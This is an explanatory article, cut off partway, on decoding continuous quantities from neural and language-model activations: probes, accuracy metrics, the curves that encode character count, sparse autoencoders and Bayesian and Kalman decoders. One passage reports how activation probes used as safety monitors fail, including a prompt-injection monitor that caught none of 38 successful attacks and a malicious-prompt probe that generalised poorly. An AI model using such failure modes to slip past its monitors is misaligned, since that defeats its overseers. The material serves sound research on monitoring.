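# Reading continuous internal quantities such as confidence, time and risk from model activations

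## What it means to read a quantity from activations

Brains and artificial neural networks both represent continuous quantities. A rat's brain represents the animal's position and the direction of its head. A language model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text, and perhaps the likelihood that its answer is right. Such a quantity is usually spread across the joint activity of many neurons or model activations, so reading it requires a rule fitted to data. Neuroscientists have built such rules for decades and call the work neural decoding. Researchers who study language models call a very similar practice probing, and often hope to learn from it what a model's text may leave out, such as how confident the model is, how much time has passed, or how risky a request is.

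### Activations, neurons and tuning curves

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which computes a new list from the output of earlier layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

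In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial list and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate this whole space, and the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single entry in the list to mean anything by itself. A quantity is more likely to lie along a direction that mixes many entries.

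Researchers usually summarize a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it sends per second. A neuron's tuning curve is its average firing rate as a function of some quantity in the world. Place cells and head-direction cells are the standard examples. A place cell, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fires when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* recounts that O'Keefe, who first described these cells with colleagues, suggested that one could fairly easily work out a rat's location from them. A head-direction cell fires most when the head points in the cell's preferred direction and less as the head turns away, which gives a bell-shaped tuning curve. According to the review *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*, the preferred directions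 in a population cover the circle evenly.

A single head-direction cell cannot determine a heading. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that a cell responds equally to two stimuli equally far on either side of its preference, so other cells are needed to tell them apart. For example, an idealised cell that prefers north might fire at 10 + 10 cos θ pulses per second, where θ is the heading measured clockwise from north. It fires at 18.7 pulses per second both at 30° east of north and at 30° west of north. A second cell that prefers east and fires at 10 + 10 sin θ has a rate of 15 at the eastern heading and 5 at the western one, so the two rates together determine the heading. When many units jointly represent one quantity like this, they form a population code. If the two rates are plotted against each other as the head makes a full turn, they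 trace a circle. This is the simplest case of the curved manifolds on which language models can also store a quantity.

### Decoders, probes and the basic experiment

A decoder is any rule that turns recorded activity into an estimate of a quantity. A probe is a decoder for an artificial network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard version as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations; put a regression in the classifier's place and the output is a number. Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation by a weight and add up the results:

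estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b without changing the language model. If the quantity is a probability, another function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

The experiment runs the same way in neuroscience and in language model research. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) divided a 75-minute recording of 46 hippocampal neurons, from rats chasing rewards on a platform, into 200-millisecond bins. They trained decoders to predict the rat's position in each bin from about two seconds of activity around it. For a language model, tokens take the place of time bins. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. They ran the text through Anthropic's model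 Claude 3.5 Haiku and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break. The input does not include this count, but a linear probe on the residual stream after the first layer recovered it almost perfectly.

The researcher must then split the labelled examples into one set for fitting the decoder and another for testing it. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can generally match 4,000 labels exactly, even if the labels are random, so a good fit on the training set doesn't show that the decoder has found the quantity. Fitting accidental patterns in the training data is called overfitting. Glaser and colleagues recommend cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until every part has served as the test set. They also recommend a separate set for choosing between decoders, since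 anyone who tries thirty layers and reports the best test score has in effect fitted the test data.

Near-duplicates cause a less obvious leak between training and test data. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, as do tokens from the same document and copies of the same question. Gao (*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, 2026) checked a published data set for predicting whether a model will refuse a request and found that 207 of its 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set.

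### Measuring how good a reading is

For a quantity with its own units, the plainest measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. Suppose a decoder of elapsed time returns 12, 18, 33 and 37 seconds where the truth is 10, 20, 30 and 40. The misses are 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the mean absolute error is 2.5 seconds. R² compares the decoder with a baseline that always returns the average of the true values:

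R² = 1 − Σ(estimate − truth)² / Σ(truth − average truth)²

Here the average is 25, the numerator is 26 and the denominator is 500, so R² is 0.948. The character-count probe above reached 0.985. A perfect decoder scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and a decoder that does worse than the baseline on test data scores below 0. Defined this way, R² also penalises a constant offset. If every estimate were ten seconds too high, R² would drop to 0.2, even though the estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true values.

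Confidence and risk usually call for other measures, because the truth in each case is a yes or no, such as whether an answer was right. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often that bet wins. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

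The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score, read as a probability, and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. For the same four answers, it is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. Lower is better, and a constant score of 0.5 always gives 0.25.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies: of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, whose standard form for neural networks appears in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions in five equal bins. Only three bins have anything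 in them:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104, where perfect calibration would give 0. Sorting the same nine predictions into ten bins raises it to about 0.18, so small differences in ECE between papers are unreliable. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps distinguish good answers from bad. A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

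The opposite failure matters more for anyone who wants magnitudes. Imagine a probe that scores four answers, two right and two wrong:

| Answer | Outcome | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B | right | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| C | wrong | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| D | wrong | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Both columns put every right answer above every wrong one, so both have an AUROC of exactly 1. But the raw scores express near-certainty about every answer, including the two wrong ones. Their Brier score is 0.47, much worse than answering 0.5 throughout, while the rescaled column gets 0.025. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) states that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) similarly object in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM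 Evaluation* that a model can inflate all its confidences equally without affecting AUROC. The repair is often easy, since a rescaling fitted on separate labelled data may be enough. But a paper that reports only AUROC doesn't show whether anyone fitted and checked one.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. An alarm needs a threshold, which determines the share of harmless cases that set it off and the share of harmful cases it catches. Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes inputs, built on activations and features of the text, that had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught 64% of the high-stakes inputs. Another monitor watched for an AI agent carrying out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. It ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922 but, with its threshold set for the same 5% limit, caught none of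 the 38 cases with a successful attack. That test was small, and Gao notes that it fell short of the sample size fixed in advance. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks of one harmless task have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

### Why an overseer would want degrees

A continuous score can separate borderline cases from flagrant ones, which a yes-or-no flag can't, and this can save money. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway, while having a second language model judge every request takes much more. They therefore set two thresholds. The system allows requests that score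 below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the second model. With about 8% of requests sent to that model, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

That scheme needs a good ranking and two well-placed cut-offs, so it would still work if the scores were wrong as probabilities. Other uses need accurate probabilities. Suppose missing a harmful request is fifty times as bad as having to review a request. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%, but this rule is useless unless about one in fifty requests with a reading of 0.02 is actually harmful. A continuous reading also shows change over time. A risk estimate that climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 over a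 long task never triggers a flag set at 0.5, but an overseer would probably like to know about it.

### Dictionary features and steering

Dictionary features, unlike probes, don't require labels. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large learned set. Each vector in the set is a feature, and researchers work out afterwards what makes it active. Using a related method, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, with overlapping tuning curves much like those of place cells.

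Steering changes activations rather than reading them. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change what the model represents or does, and observes the effect on the output.

### Three claims to keep apart

A good score on held-out data shows that a quantity can be decoded, meaning that the activations contain enough information for the kind of rule tested to recover it. This is a real finding, but it is easier to get than it looks. Glaser and colleagues note that a powerful decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, because the retina receives everything the eye sees, but this would not show that the retina's purpose is to classify images.

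The claim that a decoded number is the model's own estimate, and not just a fact about the input, needs further evidence. Suppose a model usually gets geography questions right and medical ones wrong. A probe trained to predict correctness could then do well by detecting the topic, even if the model computed nothing that could be called confidence. Gao states this concern formally. The activations of a fixed, deterministic network are a function of its input text, so they add no information about the outcome for someone who has the whole text and unlimited skill in using it. The model's own estimate would also be a function of the input, so the model could still have one, but a probe's predictive success alone cannot establish that it does. Performance on unfamiliar data gives a first hint. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for malicious prompts on Gemma-3-27b-it scored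 100% on data like its training set but 16.5% on another collection of harmful requests, which suggests that it relied on surface patterns in the wording.

Whether the model acts on the quantity is a separate question, and only an intervention tests it directly. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true character count at the end of a line with the average for a different count, and the model's decision to break the line changed accordingly. This is evidence that the model uses the character count that the probe reads. Confidence could easily be different, because a model might have a usable estimate of its own chance of error and still answer every question in the same assured tone.

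## How one number is spread over a curve in many dimensions

Heading is circular, and the activity of two idealised head-direction cells traces a circle as heading changes. Quantities that run from low to high, such as a count or an age, also tend to trace curves when the units that represent them have bell-shaped tuning. The shape of the curve determines which values a decoder is likely to confuse.

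### Why bell-shaped tuning gives a curve

Take three units that represent a quantity s between 20 and 80. Each has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a height of 10, and the peaks lie at 20, 50 and 80. If a unit with its peak at c responds with 10 · exp(−(s − c)² / 450), the responses are:

| s | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 35 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
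| 65 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Each row is a point in three-dimensional space. On a straight line, the point for s = 50 would lie halfway between the two ends, at (5.0, 1.4, 5.0). It actually lies at (1.4, 10.0, 1.4), about 10 units away.

With N units, the value s corresponds to the point (f₁(s), f₂(s), …, f_N(s)), where each f is a tuning curve. This point moves along a straight line only if every tuning curve is a copy of one common function, scaled vertically and moved up or down, for example if all the responses rise in proportion to s. Bell curves with different peaks produce a curved path instead, because some responses rise while others fall, and the mix changes whenever s passes a peak.

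Bending also changes how the distance between two points relates to the gap between their values. In the table, the point for s = 20 is 6.1 units from the point for 35 and 12.3 from that for 50, but only 12.5 from that for 65 and 14.1 from that for 80. The code separates neighbouring values well, but distance increases little once the gap exceeds about 30. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that if every tuning curve only rises or only falls, the distance keeps growing as two values move apart, and the code emphasises the contrast between the extremes.

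A linear probe can still do well on a curve like this. The rule 50 + 3 × (unit 3 − unit 1) returns 20, 32, 50, 68 and 80 for the five rows, which gives an R² of 0.993, even though it doesn't use unit 2. A high R² from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a quantity lies along a straight line.

### The dimension of the curve and the dimensions it bends through

*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) distinguishes between intrinsic and embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a position on it, which is one for any curve. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space that the shape extends into. A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two, and a twisted ring has more.

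For a circular quantity, the width of the tuning curves largely determines the embedding dimension. Any tuning curve on a circle is a sum of waves, one that peaks once per turn, one that peaks twice, and so on. If many cells share the same curve shape and their preferred directions cover the circle evenly, each wave adds two dimensions to the ring of population activity, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Pure cosine tuning contains a single wave, so the ring is a flat circle. Narrower curves contain more waves, so the ring curves through more dimensions.

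Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues measured these waves in mice in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024). They recorded from the postsubiculum, a cortical area where most excitatory neurons are head-direction cells, and from the part of the thalamus that sends it input. On average, the first ten waves contained 98% of the power in the tuning curves. With ten waves, a ring could curve through twenty dimensions, although most of the power was in the first few waves. The thalamic cells had broader tuning curves, which could be described with fewer waves.

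Researchers usually estimate the embedding dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The number of components needed to account for, say, 95% of the variance is a rough estimate of the embedding dimension. Noise adds variance in every direction, so the estimate is less certain for real recordings than for an ideal ring.

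### The head-direction ring

If a population of head-direction cells represents one circular variable, its activity should form a ring, and researchers should be able to find that ring without knowing which way the animal was facing. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* tested this on recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum of foraging mice. The analysis used only neural activity and found a connected one-dimensional structure with one hole, as expected for a ring.

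Researchers can check for a hole by placing a small ball around every data point and growing the balls until they overlap. Gaps from noise close quickly, while the hole in a real ring stays open over a wide range of ball sizes.

The same ring appeared during REM sleep, when the head is still and almost no sensory information arrives. Duszkiewicz and colleagues used the position on the ring as a substitute for the head's real direction, which it matched while the mice were awake. During REM sleep the position wandered around the ring, and tuning curves computed from it resembled the waking ones. The ring must therefore come largely from connections within the brain rather than from current sensory input.

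Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, studied awake mice that could neither see nor smell. The mice were either blind or sighted but in darkness, and the researchers had destroyed their smell receptors. The head-direction cells seemed to have lost their tuning when their activity was averaged over a ten-minute session, but the ring was still there. When the researchers computed a separate tuning curve for each full turn of the head, which took about 25 seconds on average, the tuning was sharp. The preferred directions of all the cells were drifting together, so the position on the ring no longer matched the real heading.

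The population in these animals still represented a definite direction, but it was the wrong one. A decoder trained on the true heading would therefore have failed, and a researcher might have concluded that the information was gone. The shape of the activity shows what kind of variable a population represents, but checking whether its current value is correct requires comparing that value with the world.

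### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The study of line breaks by Gurnee and colleagues is the most detailed account so far of such a curve in a language model. It concerns text with a fixed maximum line width, as in old emails or court rulings. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. In a second version, the element is number 50, and the next word, "tin", fits on the same line.

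To place a line break correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract the count from that width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku placed line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line, at every width tested.

The ten counting features came from a dictionary of ten million features. They were chosen because their average activation varied smoothly with character count. At the word "called" in the aluminum example, two of the ten were active, one covering counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, much as animals' sense of number becomes coarser for larger numbers. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the ranges reflect something in the model rather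 than an accident of one dictionary.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated shape in the next three. Reconstructing the averages from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

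Averages don't show how much individual tokens vary. To measure this variation, the researchers trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts. Its root mean squared error was 5 characters, so the count is good but somewhat imprecise.

### Why the curve ripples

Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would make them easy to distinguish but would take up a large share of the residual stream. Placing them along a straight line would use only one dimension, but the activations would vary greatly in length. If neighbouring counts must be a fixed distance apart to stand out from the noise, the activation for 150 has to be about 150 times as long as the activation for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before most computations, which removes much of the information in their length.

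A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise, and a circle shows what it gains. Give each value an angle θ, and represent it either in two dimensions or in six:

two dimensions: (cos θ, sin θ)

six dimensions: (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

All these vectors have length 1. For two values 30° apart, the distance between their vectors is 0.52 in the two-dimensional version and 1.04 in the six-dimensional one, because the six-dimensional curve bends more.

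The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily as values move apart. In six dimensions, the inner product of two vectors is 1 when their angles are equal, 0.46 when they are 30° apart, −0.33 at 60°, about 0 at 120° and −0.33 again at 180°. Because of these ripples, values 120° apart look more alike than values 60° apart, so a noisy reading can land far from the true value.

Haiku's vectors for character counts have the same pattern. As two counts move further apart, the similarity between their vectors drops below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this results from squeezing many values into few dimensions while keeping each one similar only to its neighbours. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others, and the points settled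 into a rippled curve. The argument shows that ripples are the best solution to a simplified problem, and they closely match the observed curve, but this does not prove that training solved exactly that problem.

### Comparing the count with the width of the line

The curve also makes a useful calculation possible. Transformers use attention heads to move information between tokens. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one learned matrix to produce a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to produce a key. The larger the inner product of the query and an earlier token's key, the more the head copies from that token.

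At each line break, the activation represents the width of the line just finished, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a given count points in the same direction as a slightly larger width. The inner product of the count and width vectors is then greatest when the current line is nearly full. This works for both short and long lines because the rotation shifts the whole curve.

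If the count and the width were each represented along a straight line, the head could do little more than multiply them. A count of 45 and a width of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 50 and a width of 100 would give 5,000, even though the first line of text is nearly full and the second is half empty. No threshold on the product would identify a line of text that is about to end.

One rotated head gives only a rough distance. For example, one such head produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model combines several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer, and their summed output forms a curve that clearly separates the distances. Two components capture 92% of the curve's variance. A curve apparently needs to bend less when it covers a smaller range of values.

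Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. A boundary constructed from average activations identified correct line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's incorrect predictions of the next word.

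### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the curve affects the model's behaviour by deleting the part of an early layer's activations that lies in the character-count subspace. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

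They also repeated the substitution of one count for another using only the six dimensions of the subspace, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line in the aluminum example. This is stronger evidence than deletion, which shows that the model depends on something in those dimensions but not that the position along the curve has the predicted effect.

Another experiment made the model miscount. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a changed passage in the output of tools that compare versions of code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, with the line length unchanged, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new one, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect,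 and a few, mainly from code, had a large one. Like the drifting ring in mice, this suggests an internal quantity can be wrong while the mechanism that uses it still works.

Gurnee and colleagues first trained simple regression probes and made little progress. They had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the dictionary features. Their early difficulty is a warning for anyone who wants to read less familiar quantities such as confidence or risk, for which researchers have no equivalent of counting characters to help them work out which internal variable they should find.

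### What happened in open models

Other researchers have looked for the same curve in open-weight models. The broadest attempt, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), covers the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents to a width of 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count. The last column below gives the share of variance in the averaged activations that three principal components captured.

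| Model | Best layer | R² of probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The curve reappeared in the stronger models, where the averages followed a smooth, ordered path and features from public sparse autoencoders had hill-shaped tuning curves. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, peaks near a count of 62. The probes were less accurate than in Haiku and worked best in later layers. Three components were generally enough to capture the curve, compared with six in Haiku.

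Size alone did not explain which models could predict line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of them correctly, while Pythia-410m, a much smaller model, predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text during training matters more. The Gemma-3 models predicted 64% to 75% of the breaks correctly, although the probe on Gemma-3-4B reached an R² of only 0.491. A weak linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the quantity, because the probe may fit a curved representation poorly or the model may rely on a related variable.

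The choice of line widths could explain part of the difference from Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues used many widths, but T-Tech wrapped every line to 150 characters. The character count and the distance to the limit therefore always add up to about 150, so a probe trained on this text can't show which of them the model represents. Using a single width may also explain why three components were enough. T-Tech reports that the helix in the stronger models completes one turn in about 155 positions, close to the line width. However, PCA often turns smooth sequences into waves about as long as the sequence, so this match is weak evidence for a mechanism.

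T-Tech's probes also don't show whether the models use the count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests this in Llama-3.1-8B. It finds a similar helix, and deleting the three principal directions that contain it at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested. There is therefore evidence from at least one open model, too, that a counting curve affects behaviour. Researchers have not yet shown that the other open models also rotate one curve against another.

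### Different quantities have different shapes

Character count is an unusually well-defined quantity. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, surveyed several others at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as "They are {age} years old", recorded the activation at the last token and plotted the principal components.

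| Quantity | Number of examples | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Fahrenheit | 150 | line |
| Age | 99 | line |
| Length of a sentence | 5,000 | line |
| Day of the week | 420 | circle |
| Year | 199 | helix |
| Colour | about 900 | paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface |

The shapes mostly follow the structure of the quantities. Days of the week repeat, so they form a loop with Sunday next to Monday. Temperature and age have two separate ends, so each forms a line, which may be curved. Years increase steadily, but their last digit repeats every decade, which fits a helix. Colour varies in more than one way and forms a surface.

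The shapes also affect what the model writes. When the researchers moved an activation from one value towards the next, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly. These quantities are all stated or implied in the text, though, so the survey does not establish whether a model's confidence in its own answer would have a shape, or what that shape would be.

### Whether sparse autoencoders capture the shapes

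Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is a straight direction, and Bhalla and colleagues ask how a dictionary of such features represents a curve. They say that an autoencoder captures a shape if one fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can rebuild every point on it to within a small error. It can instead tile the shape, with each feature covering a short stretch. For the circle of days, capture would mean that the same few features are active on every day and their strengths together give the position on the circle. Tiling might mean one feature for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on.

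The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, then reconstructed each shape from a growing number of features, adding the most useful first. The reconstructions kept improving even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions each shape occupies. The autoencoders had preserved the geometry but spread it over many overlapping and partly redundant features, which the researchers call dilution. For example, some features for years were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade.

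How well autoencoders capture a shape seems to depend on how many features may be active at once. In a test with 48 artificial shapes in 128 dimensions, they did best with about four active features. Unrelated shapes shared features when fewer were active, and each shape was spread over redundant features when more were. Real activations contain an unknown number of shapes with different dimensions, so no single setting is likely to suit all of them.

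A single hill-shaped feature is of limited use as a gauge because its activation rises as the quantity approaches the value at which it peaks, then falls beyond it. If a risk feature behaved this way, a low activation could mean either little risk or a great deal. Reading the quantity requires the whole group of features or a decoder that follows the curve directly.

Finding the group of features is hard when nobody knows the quantity in advance. Features for neighbouring stretches of a curve may not point in similar directions, and grouping them by direction worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, a model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to occur together or exclude each other after accounting for the activity of all the other features. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They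 still consider it a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

The method also found a shape that the researchers had not been looking for, which reflects the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is a graded representation of uncertainty as a subject the text discusses, and a model could have it without representing how likely its own answer is to be wrong.

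## Decoders that map activity to a number: regression, Bayesian methods, filters and networks

Different decoders can give very different readings of the same recording. On the hippocampal recording that Glaser and colleagues used, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.35 for the rat's position, and a recurrent network reached 0.62. Choosing a decoder mostly means choosing assumptions about how activity relates to the quantity, how noisy the activity is and, in some cases, how the quantity changes over time.

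### Ridge regression and the Wiener filter

Ordinary linear regression picks the weights that give the smallest squared error on the training data. When inputs are strongly correlated, it often picks large weights of opposite sign that fit noise. Ridge regression discourages this with a penalty on the size of the weights:

minimise Σ(truth − estimate)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Suppose two units respond almost identically. At three moments the first reads −1, 0 and 1, the second reads −1, 0.1 and 1, and the true values are −1, 0.2 and 1. Ordinary regression without a constant term fits all three exactly with weights of −1 and 2. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.42 and 0.56. If noise later makes the units read 1 and 1.3, ordinary regression returns 1.6 and ridge regression returns 1.15.

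Glaser and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method: the output changes in proportion to the input, the noise on the output is Gaussian, and the weights come from a Gaussian distribution. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for example, tries twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000 for most of its probes. A large λ pulls every estimate towards the average, so the probe underestimates high values and overestimates low ones. The estimates can therefore have the wrong magnitude even if they correlate well with the true values.

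Ridge regression is enough to recover some continuous quantities from language model activations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a moderately high R² for ridge predictions of the probability the model assigned to the text so far, adjusted for length.

Another way to constrain a probe is to shrink its input. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tries to detect unsupported answers from activations with 2,048 to 5,120 entries. It reduces them to k principal components before fitting a logistic regression, the version of linear regression whose output is a probability. The regression then has k weights and a constant to fit, instead of a weight for every entry and a constant. The components kept are the directions in which the activations vary most, so this method can discard the quantity of interest if it lies in a direction with little variance.

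The Wiener filter is linear regression on several time bins at once. For the firing rate rᵢ of each neuron i, it has a separate weight for each bin k:

estimate at time t = b + Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ rᵢ(t − k)

With 164 neurons and 14 bins, the decoder has 2,296 weights for one output. The output is still a fixed linear function of activity, so doubling a neuron's firing rate doubles its contribution. This suits neurons whose rates rise steadily with the quantity better than it suits place cells. Extra spikes from a place cell that fires most in the far corner push the estimate further in that direction, possibly past the wall.

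### The Bayesian decoder

A Bayesian decoder starts from the tuning curves. For each possible value s, it works out how likely the observed activity would be if s were true, and multiplies this likelihood by the prior, the probability of s before anyone looks at the activity:

p(s | activity) ∝ p(s) × p(r₁ | s) × p(r₂ | s) × … × p(r_N | s)

The result, called the posterior, assigns a probability to every value of s. Multiplying the neurons' likelihoods together assumes that their fluctuations are independent once s is fixed. Decoders that make this assumption are called naive Bayes decoders.

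A hypothetical rat with two place cells is on a track with three places. In one time bin, the first cell fires three spikes and the second fires one. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard simple model of random firing, the posterior over the three places is as follows.

| Place | Expected spikes, cell 1 | Expected spikes, cell 2 | Posterior, all places equally likely beforehand | Posterior, rat in the middle 80% of the time |
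|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1 | 57% | 15% |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 39% | 84% |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 4% | 1% |

The fourth column gives more information than a single best guess, because it shows that the right end is very unlikely while the left end and the middle are both plausible. The last column uses the same spikes with a prior of 10% for the left, 80% for the middle and 10% for the right, which moves the best guess from the left to the middle.

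Glaser and colleagues warn that when a decoder includes prior information, its output reflects both the neural activity and the prior, and the two are hard to separate. Someone who sees only the 84% can't tell that the activity pointed weakly to the left. A prior that matches the rat's habits makes the reading more accurate on average, so it may be useful in a prosthesis, but it is a problem when the aim is to find out what the neurons represent.

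Ordinary probes also contain a prior, though it is less visible. A logistic probe's constant b partly reflects the share of positive cases in the training data. If half the training requests were harmful but only 1% are harmful in use, a reading of 0.5 should be corrected to 0.01, provided that the activations within each class are distributed as they were in training.

The independence assumption causes another kind of error. If two neurons share the same noise, the decoder counts one piece of evidence twice and gives a posterior that is too narrow.

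### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter adds an assumption about time: the quantity changes smoothly, according to a linear rule with some random variation. At every step it keeps an estimate m and a variance v, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For a single quantity that the recording measures directly, with noise, the steps are:

1. Predict. Move m according to the rule to get m′, and add the variance q of the random variation: v′ = v + q.
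2. Compute the gain: K = v′ / (v′ + r), where r is the variance of the measurement noise.
3. Correct. With the new measurement z, the estimate becomes m′ + K(z − m′) and the variance becomes (1 − K)v′.

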